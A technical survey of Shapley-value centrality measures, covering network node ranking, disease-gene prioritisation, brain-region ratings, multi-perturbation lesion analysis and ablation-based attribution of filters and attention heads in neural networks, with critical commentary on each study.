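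But the Shapley ranking's advantage over counting traffic comes from a single difference on one network. Nodes 9 and 15 were switched off under both rankings, but the third node was 16 under the Shapley ranking and 21 under the traffic ranking. An operator of a network this small could test all 286 ways to choose three of the 13 transit nodes.

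## Ranking genes by their place in biological networks

Many diseases involve a large number of genes that act together, so biologists often study genes as the nodes of a network. In a co-expression network, a link joins two genes whose activity rises and falls together across samples from different patients. In a protein interaction network, a link joins two genes whose proteins bind to each other or work together in some other way. Testing a gene in the laboratory is slow, so biologists could use a good ranking to decide which genes to test first.

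### Starting from genes already known to matter

Researchers usually know some of the genes involved in a disease before they start. In 2010 Moretti, Fragnelli and colleagues proposed an association game that uses this knowledge, and Moretti (2016) summarized it in *Game theory and practice*. The analyst chooses a set of key genes, such as those known to be involved in chromosome damage, and records which of the genes under study interact with each one. A coalition is worth the number of key genes whose partners all belong to it.

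Moretti's example has four genes, numbered 1 to 4, and three key genes, a, b and c. Gene a interacts only with gene 1, b with 1 and 3, and c with 3 and 4. A coalition gains a key gene when the last of that gene's partners joins. Each partner is equally likely to be last, so the partners share one unit equally for each key gene.

This is the same calculation as the β-measure for directed networks. There a coalition needed only one of a node's dominators, while here it needs all of the partners, but the Shapley value is the same in both cases. *The CriticalSet problem* (2026) uses a game of the same form to find the contributors on whom the most items depend, and computes the scores in a single pass over the links.

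The next step adds the links among the four genes, which are 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. As in Myerson's theory, genes can now cooperate only if they are connected, so genes 1 and 3 need gene 2 to count as a group. The unit from b is therefore split three ways. A gene's final score is its Myerson value minus its Shapley value, the same difference that Gómez and colleagues used.

| Gene | Key genes it interacts with | Shapley value | Myerson value | Score |
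|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 1.5 | 1.333 | −0.167 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | b, c | 1 | 0.833 | −0.167 |
| 4 | c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Gene 2 ranks first although it doesn't interact with any key gene. The score can therefore pick out intermediaries that a list of the key genes' partners would miss. The score is a poor guide to direct association with key genes, since gene 1 has the most direct association but ties for last place.

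Computing the exact score requires finding every minimal connected set that joins the partners of a key gene, and there can be a huge number of these. So for a network of 201 genes and 2,083 links, Moretti and colleagues used only the sets that join the partners by shortest paths. Genes that lie only on longer paths got a score of 0, even if their exact score was not 0.

### Giving each gene its own weight

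The association game divides genes into those that are known to matter and the rest. Cesari, Algaba and colleagues (2018), in *An application of the Shapley value to the analysis of co-expression networks*, instead give each gene i a weight kᵢ for its importance. They had introduced the method a year earlier in *A game theoretic neighbourhood-based relevance index*. A coalition is worth the total weight of the genes in it or adjacent to it, so this is the coverage game with weights. The coverage formula then needs only one change, which is to replace the 1 at the top of each fraction with the weight of the gene being covered:

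φᵢ = kᵢ/(1 + dᵢ) + Σ kᵤ/(1 + dᵤ), summed over all neighbours u of i.

Suppose C is the only key gene in the example tree, with a weight of 1, and the other weights are 0. B, C, D and E then score ¼ each, and A scores 0. C gets no more credit for its own importance than each of its neighbours does. Cesari and colleagues consider this equal split a merit, and it is one of the four conditions from which they derive the Shapley value. It also means that a key gene keeps less of its own weight the more links it has, from all of it with no links to a hundredth with 99.

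Cesari and colleagues illustrate the unweighted score with a tree of 21 genes. The gene in the middle has five neighbours, each linked to three outer genes that have no other links. All four classical measures rank the middle gene first, but the Shapley value gives it 1.17 and each of its neighbours 1.87. Removing the middle gene would leave five groups of four, whereas removing one of its neighbours would leave three genes with no links. They conclude that the score shows which genes keep a network's regulation working, but accept that this interpretation fails in networks with many cliques.

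### Lung cancer genes

The data came from 107 samples in a study of adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. Cesari and colleagues linked two genes if the correlation between their activity levels was above 0.8, which gave a network of 2,154 genes and 24,821 links. They then compared the top 5% of genes (108) under the unweighted Shapley value and under the classical measures.

| Ranking | Genes linked to the top 108 | Top genes shared with the Shapley value |
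|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1,412 | 108 |
| Betweenness | 1,423 | 66 |
| Degree | 1,062 | 49 |
| Closeness | 668 | 40 |
| Eigenvector | 383 | 28 |

The Shapley value did much better than degree, as it did in Dharmawan and colleagues' tests on the citation network. Betweenness did slightly better still, even though the coverage game rewards this kind of reach. Removing the top genes had nearly the same effect under both rankings, breaking the network into 165 pieces for the Shapley value and 170 for betweenness. The Shapley value's practical advantage over betweenness here is that it is faster to compute.

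The ranking could also depend on the correlation cut-off for linking two genes. Cesari and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated genes with random correlations. Only 5 of the top 50 genes at a cut-off of 0.7 were still in the top 50 at 0.9, when chance alone would give 2.5 on average. Random data contain no real pattern, so the ranking might be more stable for real genes. Repeating the test on the lung data would have shown whether it is.

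Cesari and colleagues also ranked the genes with two sets of weights. In one, 23 known lung cancer genes had a weight of 1 and all others had 0. In the other, a program found overlapping clusters of closely linked genes, and each gene's weight was the number of clusters it belonged to. They looked up the top 100 genes from each ranking in a database of known cancer genes.

| Weights | Known cancer genes in the top 100 | Of these, not among the 23 lung cancer genes |
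|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5 | 1 |
| 23 lung cancer genes | 20 | 5 |
| Number of clusters | 11 | 9 |

Of the 20 cancer genes in the second row, 15 were among the 23 that the researchers had put in, as Cesari and colleagues point out, so the count is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears. The formula makes this overlap likely because a key gene with few links keeps a large share of its own weight (half if it has one link, a third if it has two). A fairer test would leave out some of the 23 genes and check whether the ranking recovers them from the rest.

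The cluster weights did best at finding cancer genes that weren't on the list. It is hard to judge how good nine is, though, because Cesari and colleagues don't give the same count for the top genes by degree or betweenness, or for 100 random genes. The Shapley value also selected some genes that no classical measure did. With equal weights there were 19 of these, none of them a known cancer gene. With the 23 lung cancer genes as weights there were 71, including 16 cancer genes, but all of those 16 except the liver cancer gene *G6PC* were inputs. With cluster weights there were 33, including three cancer genes: *GNAT1* (leukaemia), *CD1B* (lung cancer) and *GML* (glioblastoma, a brain tumour).

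### Autism genes

Sun, Moretti and colleagues (2020), in *Game theoretic centrality*, took the weights from patients' DNA. They used the genomes of 1,965 children, 1,616 with autism and 349 without, from 756 families in which at least two children had autism. For each child, they listed the genes in which both copies carried a mutation likely to stop the gene working. After filtering, 965 genes remained.

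A gene's weight is its Shapley value in another game, the microarray game, in which a coalition's value is the share of children whose disrupted genes all belong to it. This game has the same form as the association game, with children in place of key genes. A child with four disrupted genes contributes ¼ to each of them, and a gene's weight is its average contribution over all the children. A mutation therefore counts for more in a child who has few others.

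Sun and colleagues calculated one set of weights from the children with autism and another from those without. They put each set into Cesari and colleagues' formula, using a network of 273 protein interactions from the STRING database. Each gene's final score was the absolute difference between its two results. They also ranked the genes with all weights equal to 1, and selected the top 5%, or 48 genes, from each ranking.

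| Ranking | Genes selected | Selected genes that interact with a known autism gene |
|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 48 | 39 |
| Weights from the children's DNA | 48 | 6 |
| Earlier method without a network | 67 | 9 |

The known autism genes came from three published lists, which included hardly any of the selected genes. For example, the ranking with equal weights had only one gene, *GRIA1*, in common with a list of 69 genes with rare variants linked to autism. Sun and colleagues therefore counted interactions between the selected genes and the listed ones. They also found that the selected genes were unusually common in 27 biological pathways, including several in the immune system that other researchers had connected with autism. Four of the selected genes, *HLA-A*, *HLA-B*, *HLA-G* and *HLA-DRB1*, belong to a group with a central role in immunity, and earlier studies had linked them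 to autism.

All four came from the ranking with equal weights, as did *GRIA1*. That ranking didn't use the children's diagnoses. It depended only on which 965 genes were in the network and how their proteins interact, so the top genes would have been the same for families with a different condition and mutations in the same genes. The overlap with autism research may still be real, but it can't come from a difference between children with and without autism.

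The other ranking does use the diagnoses, but because it takes the absolute difference, a gene can rank high when it is disrupted more often in the children *without* autism. Selecting the top 5% also yields 48 genes even if the two groups differ only by chance. The earlier method, which some of the same researchers had applied to these families, repeatedly resampled the children to check for chance differences.

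The network can't have influenced many of the scores much either. Its 273 links can connect at most 546 genes, so at least 419 of the 965 genes have no links, and their scores are just the difference between the two weights. The top 48 include several pseudogenes, which are defunct copies of genes and don't normally produce a protein that could interact with others.

Three genes, *ATP6AP1*, *GUCY2F* and *GUCA1C*, ranked high by the weighted score but not by degree, betweenness or PageRank. Mutations in *ATP6AP1* can cause an immune deficiency with cognitive impairment, and the other two genes belong to a signalling pathway that researchers have associated with autism. All three are reasonable candidates for further study, but their connection to autism is indirect.

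### Genes that have many links because they are well studied

Sun and colleagues warn that highly connected genes are more likely to interact with known autism genes by chance. This may explain much of the gap between 39 and 6, because they took the links for both the ranking and the check from the same database, STRING. STRING also draws some of its links from the text of published papers, so a gene can gain links just because many people have written about it.

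*Towards the identification of essential genes using targeted genome sequencing* (2006) reports that 42% of the best-connected yeast proteins were essential for survival, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Coulomb and colleagues had argued that much of this pattern came from small experiments that favoured essential genes, and the pattern disappeared when they used whole-genome screens. Other researchers replied that those screens were too unreliable and incomplete to settle the matter. In the network used by *PhenoRank* (2018), a method for ranking disease genes, cancer genes have an average of 99.5 links and genes for inherited metabolic disorders have 18.2, perhaps partly because cancer is better studied.

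The coverage score may be even more vulnerable to this bias than degree, because the Shapley value rewards a well-studied gene surrounded by neglected ones. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (2015) explains that researchers choose a "bait" protein that interests them and test which others interact with it. Suppose a popular bait has ten partners, none of which anyone has tested as bait. Each partner has one recorded link, so the bait scores 1/11 + 10 × 1/2 = 5.09. If later experiments find nine more links for each partner, the bait's score falls to 11 × 1/11 = 1, although its degree is still 10.

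This problem affects the links in the lung cancer network less, because the technology measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, whether or not anyone is interested in them. But it does affect the check against known genes. Cesari and colleagues found that papers on adenocarcinoma mentioned 70 of the top 100 genes in the unweighted ranking, but without a comparison group, this could mean only that scientists have written about most of the genes in the network.

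Neither study corrects for the bias, but there are several ways to do so. *Haploinsufficiency predictions without study bias* (2015) measures how well studied a gene is by the number of papers about it, which would make it possible to compare genes that have received equal attention. *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (2024) tries three corrections to the link counts:

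- counting only the links found when a protein was not the bait,
- dividing a protein's links by the number of times it was the bait,
- using a single screen that covers nearly all human proteins.

Another control is a network in which every protein has the same number of links. *Network-based Phenome-Genome Association Prediction by Bi-Random Walk* (2015) uses one to test several other ranking methods on newly discovered disease genes, and those methods performed about as well as on the original network. The unweighted Shapley value could not rank genes in such a network, because every node would score 1. With weights, a gene's score would be the average weight of the gene and its neighbours, so the test would show whether being near important genes is informative in itself.

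Correcting for the bias matters most for genes with few recorded links. *DADA* (2011) shows that two standard network methods were good at picking out a highly connected disease gene from 99 others in the same region of a chromosome, but did poorly when the gene had fewer than six links. Genes with so few links are often ones that nobody has studied yet, and a ranking would be most useful for these.

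### Tests that don't rely on known genes

Neither Cesari and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested their top genes in the laboratory, though Sun and colleagues call for such experiments. *Enhancing Omics Analyses Through Coalitional Games and Shapley Values* (2026), which reviews both studies, still describes careful experimental validation as necessary. It also notes that the results depend strongly on the value function and that a Shapley value doesn't show that a gene causes anything.

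A recent yeast study, *Predictive models of the genetic bases underlying budding yeast fitness* (2026), suggests what such a comparison could look like, although it uses Shapley values to explain a model that predicts how well yeast grows, not to measure centrality in a network. The gene pairs that mattered most together in the model were no more likely than other pairs to have an experimentally confirmed interaction. One possible reason is that many of the experiments used different conditions, including a much lower dose of the fungicide benomyl.

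A value function can also measure what genes do instead of how many links they have. *Efficient Shapley values computation for Boolean network models of gene regulation* (2026) uses models in which each gene is either on or off and influences others according to fixed rules. A program switches genes off or forces them on, and the Shapley value measures how much each one affects the outcome. A gene's recorded links therefore don't raise its score unless they change the outcome, though the score is only as reliable as the model's rules.

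## Measuring what brain regions and artificial neurons contribute

The brain is a directed network because each connection between two regions carries signals one way. Researchers can assign a value to a set of regions using only a map of the connections among them, as in Myerson's games, or they can run experiments that disable all the other regions and measure how well the brain performs a task.

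### Rating regions by their wiring

*Shapley ratings in brain networks* (Kötter, Reid and colleagues, 2007) ranks regions of the macaque cerebral cortex by their Shapley values, using the wiring between them. The value function, proposed by Abraham and colleagues in 2006, is the number of strongly connected components in a set of regions. A strongly connected component is a group, as large as possible, in which every region can send signals to every other, directly or through other members. A low number means the set is well connected, so the most important regions have the lowest Shapley values.

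Suppose that regions 1 and 2 send signals to each other, and that one-way connections run from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 2. The set {1, 2, 3} has two components, {1, 2} and {3}, because region 3 has no connection back to 1 or 2. Adding region 4 completes a loop and joins all four regions into one component. The Shapley values of regions 1 to 4 are 1/2, −1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. Region 2 has the lowest value and is the most important, while region 1 has the highest and is the least important. The values add up to 1 because the whole network is one component.

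When every connection runs both ways, the components are the connected parts of the set. Attachment centrality then equals 2 × (1 − this rating), so the two measures rank the nodes identically. In the example tree, the rating is 1 minus half the degree.

Kötter and colleagues rated 30 areas of the visual cortex. V4, an area sensitive to colour, had by far the lowest rating, followed by the frontal eye field (FEF) and area 46. The researchers advise caution about the last two, which are the only areas in the network from the front of the brain. Among 12 areas of the prefrontal cortex, the top three were areas 9, 24 and 12.

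Counting connections would have identified the same three prefrontal areas, since only they connect to all the others. The correlation between the rating and Kötter and colleagues' version of degree was −0.87 in the visual cortex and −0.91 in the prefrontal cortex. Betweenness correlated with the rating about as strongly, at −0.85 and −0.91. The correlations are negative because a low rating means an important area. In 5,000 random networks of 11 nodes, betweenness alone explained about 79% of the variation in the ratings, and degree about 48%.

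The rating placed the primary visual cortex, V1, among the least important areas, although damage to V1 causes blindness. Kötter and colleagues note that their network leaves out V1's input from outside the cortex. Without that input, V1 is one area among many, and signals between the others can easily bypass it. The rating may still describe the wiring correctly, but it can't show what an animal would lose if V1 were damaged.

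### Counting the pairs that can communicate

Musegaas, Dietzenbacher and Borm (2016), in *On Shapley Ratings in Brain Networks*, objected that the earlier game is not superadditive. In the network of four regions, {1, 2} is worth 1 and {3, 4} is worth 2, but all four together are worth only 1. They also objected that some ratings are negative, which makes it meaningless to say that one region is twice as influential as another.

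In their replacement game, a set's worth is the number of ordered pairs of its members in which the first can send signals to the second along connections within the set. The set {1, 2} is worth 2, {2, 3} is worth 1, and the set of all four regions is worth 12. The regions' Shapley values are 2.17, 4.17, 2.83 and 2.83, and a high value now means that a region is important. When all connections run both ways, this is the messages game of Gómez and colleagues.

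| Node of the example tree | Components (low is important) | Pairs (high is important) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 5.00 |
| C | −0.5 | 6.67 |
| D | 0.5 | 2.83 |
| E | 0.5 | 2.83 |

The two objections are not very strong. In the earlier game a lower worth is better, so the fall from 3 to 1 when the two sets join is a gain, and reversing the sign makes the game superadditive. Subtracting the number of components from the number of regions also removes the negative scores. Region 2 would then score 2.33 times as much as region 1, compared with 1.92 times in the new game. The more important change is that the new game gives value to one-way communication. In the earlier game, the connection from 2 to 3 adds nothing to {2, 3} because no connection runs from 3 back to 2.

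The new game also allows for connections that anatomists haven't confirmed. Each possible connection has a probability, and the value of a set of regions is the expected number of pairs that can communicate. Suppose a connection from region 1 to region 4 exists with probability p. Regions 1 and 4 each gain p/3, region 2 loses p/6 and region 3 loses p/2, because signals from 1 to 4 don't have to pass through 2 and 3 if the connection exists. Since the Shapley value is additive, each region's score is the average of its scores in all the possible networks, weighted by the probability of each network.

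Nine connections in the prefrontal map were uncertain. Kötter and colleagues had calculated one set of ratings with all nine absent and another with all nine present. Musegaas and colleagues gave each connection a probability of ½ of being present, which amounts to averaging over all 512 possible networks.

The rankings changed little. The top five visual areas were the same, although area 46 fell from third to fifth and VP rose from fifth to third. Areas 9, 24 and 12 still ranked highest in the prefrontal cortex. Area 8B, which had been in the bottom three when the uncertain connections were absent, rose to eighth. The new probabilities may explain the rise, because some of the area's outgoing connections were missing from the data, but Musegaas and colleagues also changed the game at the same time, which may have contributed.

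Better data changed the ratings more than the new game did. Kötter and colleagues had also rated the areas using an updated prefrontal map with only one uncertain connection. On that map, area 24 lost much of its importance, leaving areas 12, 9 and 46 ranked highest. Musegaas and colleagues used the older map.

### Why single lesions miss backups

Scoring regions by performance avoids the problem with V1, but the usual experiment disables only one region at a time. Suppose a task needs at least one of two regions, X and Y. Performance is 1 if either works and 0 if neither does. Disabling only X leaves performance at 1 because Y still works, and the same holds for disabling only Y. Someone who tried only single lesions would conclude that neither region matters.

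The Shapley value also counts what X adds when Y is missing. If the regions are added in random order, whichever of the two is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each scores ½. A single lesion corresponds to the semivalue that puts all its weight on the coalition of all the other regions, which always includes the backup.

If the task needs both regions, each single lesion lowers performance by 1, but the Shapley values are again ½ each. Shapley values therefore give a backup region credit but don't distinguish it from a region the task requires. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) describes a measure of interaction that separates the two cases. It equals what two parts contribute together minus what each contributes when the other is disabled. For two parts that back each other up, this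 is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for two parts that need each other, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, turned this idea into a general method, which works as follows:

1. Disable a combination of parts and measure how well the system performs the task. The result is the worth of the coalition of parts that still work.
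2. Repeat this for as many combinations as is practical.
3. Train a statistical model on the results and use it to predict performance for the combinations that nobody has tested.
4. Compute the Shapley values from the measured and predicted results, or estimate them by sampling random orders if there are too many parts.

Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and on data from experiments in which researchers had temporarily cooled regions of cats' brains.

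Kaufman and colleagues then applied the method to five yeast genes that help cells copy damaged DNA. They measured performance by how many cells survived ultraviolet light, compared with normal yeast. The researchers had measured 21 of the 32 possible gene combinations by deleting genes. To check how well the missing results could be predicted, they left out each measured result in turn and predicted it from the others. These predictions explained 79.6% of the variance. The genes *RAD18* and *REV3* scored highest, and *CTF18* contributed only 4%.

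They also summarized the results in a short formula, in which each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if not:

repair = *RAD18* × (0.26 *REV3* + 0.17 *RAD24* + 0.12 *ELG1* + 0.20 *REV3* × *RAD24* + 0.15 *REV3* × *ELG1* + 0.10 *RAD24* × *ELG1*).

The genes in each term share its credit equally, so the formula gives Shapley values of 0.425 for *RAD18*, 0.247 for *REV3*, 0.185 for *RAD24* and 0.143 for *ELG1*. Deleting them one at a time would lower the formula's value by 1, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37. Single deletions would have been enough to rank the genes, since they give the same order. The orders match because every number in the formula is positive, which means that these genes help each other and none acts as a backup.

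The second test used eight pairs of sensory neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers had killed different combinations of these neurons with a laser and measured the worms' performance as how often they reached an attractive chemical minus how often they reached a control spot. The ASE pair was the most important for all four chemicals tested. The ASH pair had a negative score, so worms did better on average without it. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

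Only 31 of the 256 combinations were tested experimentally, and the model's predictions explained between 65% and 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical. Kaufman and colleagues argue that errors mostly cancel out when the Shapley value averages over so many predictions, but this is true only if the predictions aren't consistently too high or too low. They also point out that biological experiments rarely disable many parts at once. The Shapley value gives these large lesions as much weight as small ones, so it relies most on the model's predictions for large lesions, where there is the least data to correct them.

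In people, researchers must rely on lesions caused by illness. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies the method to patients' movement problems, treating 150 brain areas as players and the rest of the brain as one more. No group of patients could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of damaged areas. Strokes also tend to damage areas supplied by the same artery together, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of neighbouring areas.

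Predictions are unnecessary when there are few enough players to test every combination. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* (2025) divides the brain into seven subnetworks, which have only 128 combinations. But here the worth of a combination is the accuracy of a computer program that receives data only from those subnetworks. A high score therefore means that a subnetwork's data are useful to the program, but the brain may not need that subnetwork for the task.

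### Filters in an image classifier

Artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains, because a researcher can disable any combination of units and immediately restore them. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. A filter responds to one pattern, such as diagonal stripes, wherever it appears in the image. The value of a set of filters was the network's accuracy when all the other filters were disabled.

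Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Matching the damage from removing the top 30 took about twice as many filters when they were chosen by an earlier method based on gradients. In tests on four kinds of object, removing filters chosen by Shapley value also did more damage than removing filters chosen by the effect of removing each one alone. Ghorbani and Zou didn't compare the Shapley value with greedy removal, which would test the remaining filters again after each step.

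Ghorbani and Zou used a different value function to repair another network, which was trained to identify gender from photographs of faces. They scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces, then disabled those with the most negative scores. This raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. They calculated the scores on half of the photographs and tested the repair on the other half.

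The calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 computers, even with two shortcuts. The program concentrated on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. It also stopped removing filters in each random order once the network no longer worked, which happened after only about 10% of them were gone.

This fragility limits how well the Shapley value can find backups in a large network. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network works perfectly with at least 90% of its filters and not at all with fewer. An indispensable filter adds 1 if it arrives among the last 10%, so it scores 0.1. A filter with one backup adds 1 only if it arrives that late and its backup arrives even later, so it scores about 0.005. That is a twentieth of the indispensable filter's score, compared with half in the example with two regions. A score that small would be easy to miss in a sampled estimate.

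### Experts and attention heads in language models

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues extended multi-perturbation analysis to outputs with many values, such as the pixels of a picture. Each pixel becomes a separate game with the same players, and testing one combination of players gives a result for every pixel. They applied the method to an image generator and to Mixtral, a language model with 256 experts, which are parts of the model that each process only some of the text.

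Some recent methods score components without disabling any of them. *SHAPE* (2026) estimates an expert's importance from how often it works with other experts and how often they work without it. The estimate is meant to help decide which experts to delete when repeated tests would take too much computation, and the paper states that it isn't an exact Shapley value.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on other words in the text. A head's score depends on how varied its attention is, both alone and in pairs with other heads, but not in larger groups. This method takes little computation, but it measures activity instead of performance. A head can attend to many different words without improving the model's answers.

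Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that backups are a real problem in language models. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. Disabling all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads took over.

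Gong and colleagues' method, which doesn't use the Shapley value, disables the three main heads first and then measures how much more each remaining head matters than before. In the example with two regions, disabling X first increases the damage from losing Y from 0 to 1. The method ranked a backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals and 50% for guessing. It needs only two tests per head, plus two that all the heads share. But it depends on knowing which heads to disable first. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.

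### What it means to disable a part

All the performance scores compare a part that works with one that doesn't, but the studies use different versions of "doesn't work".

| Study | Parts | How they are disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Keinan and colleagues | Regions of cats' brains | Temporary cooling |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yeast genes | Deletion |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Roundworm neurons | Killing with a laser |
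| *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* | Areas of the human brain | Damage from a stroke |
| Ghorbani and Zou | Image filters | Fixing the output at its average |
| Dixit and colleagues | Artificial neurons and experts | Setting the output to zero, or leaving out the expert |
| Gong and colleagues | Attention heads | Setting the output to zero |

A brain can reorganize in the months after a stroke, so other areas may have taken over some of the damaged area's work before anyone measures the patient's performance. Briefly cooling a region gives the brain less time to reorganize.

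Removing a unit from an artificial network requires choosing a value to replace its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. Alternatives include the unit's average output, its output for a different input, random noise, and whichever constant does the least harm.

Suppose that a unit always outputs 5 and that later units rely on this. Replacing the 5 with 0 could ruin the network's performance, while replacing it with the unit's average output changes nothing, because the average is also 5. The unit could therefore have a high Shapley value if removed units are set to 0, but its value would be exactly 0 if they are set to their average. Setting a unit to 0 tests whether the network relies on its output at all, while using the average tests only whether the network relies on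 that output varying.

There is little evidence on how much the choice of replacement changes real rankings. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing outputs with averages often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another, so the main analysis used zeros. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tests how well it recalls facts. The same group came first whether the replacement was zero, the average or the output for another input. Both studies removed heads or groups directly and didn't calculate Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou used only averages, so it is unclear whether the 20 filters that mattered most to their network would still rank highest with zeros.

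## What the measures share, and how they differ from the classical ones

The measures for brain regions and image filters need experiments to determine the worth of a set. Most of the others need only a list of links, so the example tree is enough to compare them.

| Node | Degree | Summed distance | Betweenness | Coverage | Myerson | Connectivity | Attachment | Shapley value of group betweenness |
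|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.83 | 3.67 | −0.07 | 1 | −0.67 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.08 | 6.00 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 7.67 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.33 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.83 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.58 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.83 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.58 |

The summed distance measures closeness, so a lower figure means a more central node. The Myerson values are for v(S) = |S|².

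All eight measures rank C first and B second, but they differ on where A ranks relative to D and E. Degree, betweenness and attachment centrality give the three nodes the same score, because each has one link and connects no other nodes. The coverage game scores A higher, because fewer other nodes can cover A's neighbour. The other four measures score A lower. A is farthest from the rest, which lowers its closeness and means it shares more credit with intermediaries in the Myerson value and the Shapley value of group betweenness. In the connectivity game, A disconnects more coalitions by joining them than D or E does.

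On larger networks, the game-theoretic measures can also rank different nodes first. Cesari and colleagues give an example with 13 nodes. The middle node has three neighbours, each in a separate clique of four.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Coverage | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle node | 3 | 48 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Its three neighbours | 4 | 27 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| The other nine nodes | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

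The coverage game ranks the middle node last, because many other nodes can cover its neighbours. Attachment centrality ranks it first, as betweenness does, because the cliques have no other connection to each other. Both game-theoretic scores are Shapley values, so the rankings differ only because the value functions do.

### Every centrality is the Shapley value of some game

Skibski and colleagues prove that any centrality at all can be written as a game-theoretic one. Let c(i) be the score that some centrality gives to node i, and let a coalition be worth the sum of its members' scores:

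v(S) = Σ c(i), summed over all i in S.

When node i joins a coalition, the coalition's worth rises by c(i), whichever nodes are already in it. Any average of these marginal contributions is also c(i), so the Shapley value and every other semivalue give each node its original score.

For betweenness in the example tree, {B, C} is worth 3 + 5 = 8 in this game. C adds 5 to every coalition it joins, so cooperation has no effect. In the game of group betweenness, {B, C} is worth only 3.

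The label "game-theoretic" therefore fits every measure, even a score based on the alphabetical order of the nodes' names. Skibski and colleagues take the theorem as a sign of how versatile the approach is, but it also means that readers can't tell from the label what a measure rewards.

Istrate, Bonchiş and Gatină (2020), in *It's Not Whom You Know*, use the same construction and admit that it is "in some sense, 'cheating'", because it builds the finished scores into the game. They looked for a more natural game, in which each node has certain skills, each task requires certain skills and yields a profit, and a coalition is worth the total profit of the tasks it can complete. Degree is easy to express as such a game, by making each link a task that requires both its endpoints and yields a profit of 2.

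Eigenvector centrality can't be the Shapley value of a game whose profits are fixed rational numbers. In a chain of three nodes, the middle node scores √2 times as much as either end, but the Shapley values of such a game are rational, so their ratios are too. This result is narrow, because the argument would not exclude eigenvector centrality rounded to ten decimal places.

### Limiting what a coalition's worth can depend on

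Games with a restricted value function do have something in common, and this is the better response to the theorem. Skibski and colleagues define three classes of measure and find the conditions that identify each one.

| Class | A coalition's worth depends only on | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | The links among its members and the links among the other nodes | Fairness |
| Induced | Its members and the links among them | Edge balanced contributions |
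| Edge-induced | The links among its members | Balanced contributions, and a score of 0 for every node in a network without links |

Every edge-induced measure is induced, and every induced measure is separable. A centrality meets the table's condition for one of these kinds exactly when some value function of that kind produces it. This equivalence holds for the Shapley value and any other semivalue that gives some weight to every coalition size.

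These restrictions greatly reduce the number of different worths a coalition can have. Five nodes have ten possible links, so they can form 1,024 different networks. Without restrictions, a coalition of two nodes could have a different worth in each network. In a separable game it can have at most 16 different worths, and in an induced game at most two, depending on whether the two nodes are linked.

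Myerson's fairness condition requires a new link to change the scores of the two nodes it joins equally. Every separable game meets this condition, because a link can change a coalition's worth only if the coalition contains both nodes or neither, and the two nodes have the same role in each case.

Edge balanced contributions compares two missing links. Adding one of them must change what a node gains from the other by the same amount, whichever link comes first. Suppose X and Y are linked, the links W–X and Y–Z are missing, and v(S) = |S|² in Myerson's game. Adding W–X raises W's score by 1.67, or by 2.17 if Y–Z is already there. The extra 0.5 is W's share of the credit for the pair of W and Z, which need both links to reach each other. For the same reason, adding Y–Z raises Z's score by 0.5 more if W–X is already there.

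The balanced contributions property requires that, for any two nodes i and j, removing all of j's links changes i's score by as much as removing all of i's links changes j's score.

Attachment centrality is edge-induced because members without links add nothing to a coalition's worth. The connectivity game is induced but not edge-induced, because a connected coalition loses its worth when a node without links joins it. The measure Narayanam and colleagues proposed in 2014 for finding "gatekeepers" is separable but not induced. Its worth for a coalition is based on how badly removing the coalition breaks up the rest of the network, so it depends on the links among nodes outside the coalition.

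The coverage game belongs to none of the three classes, because the worth of {B} depends on B's links to A and C, which are outside the coalition. No other value function that gives the same scores would belong to them either, because the scores are not fair. Adding the link A–B to the rest of the example tree raises B's score by 0.33 and lowers A's by 0.17.

The Shapley value of group betweenness isn't fair either. In a chain of six nodes, adding a link between the second node and the last raises the second node's score by 0.93 and the last node's by 1.13.

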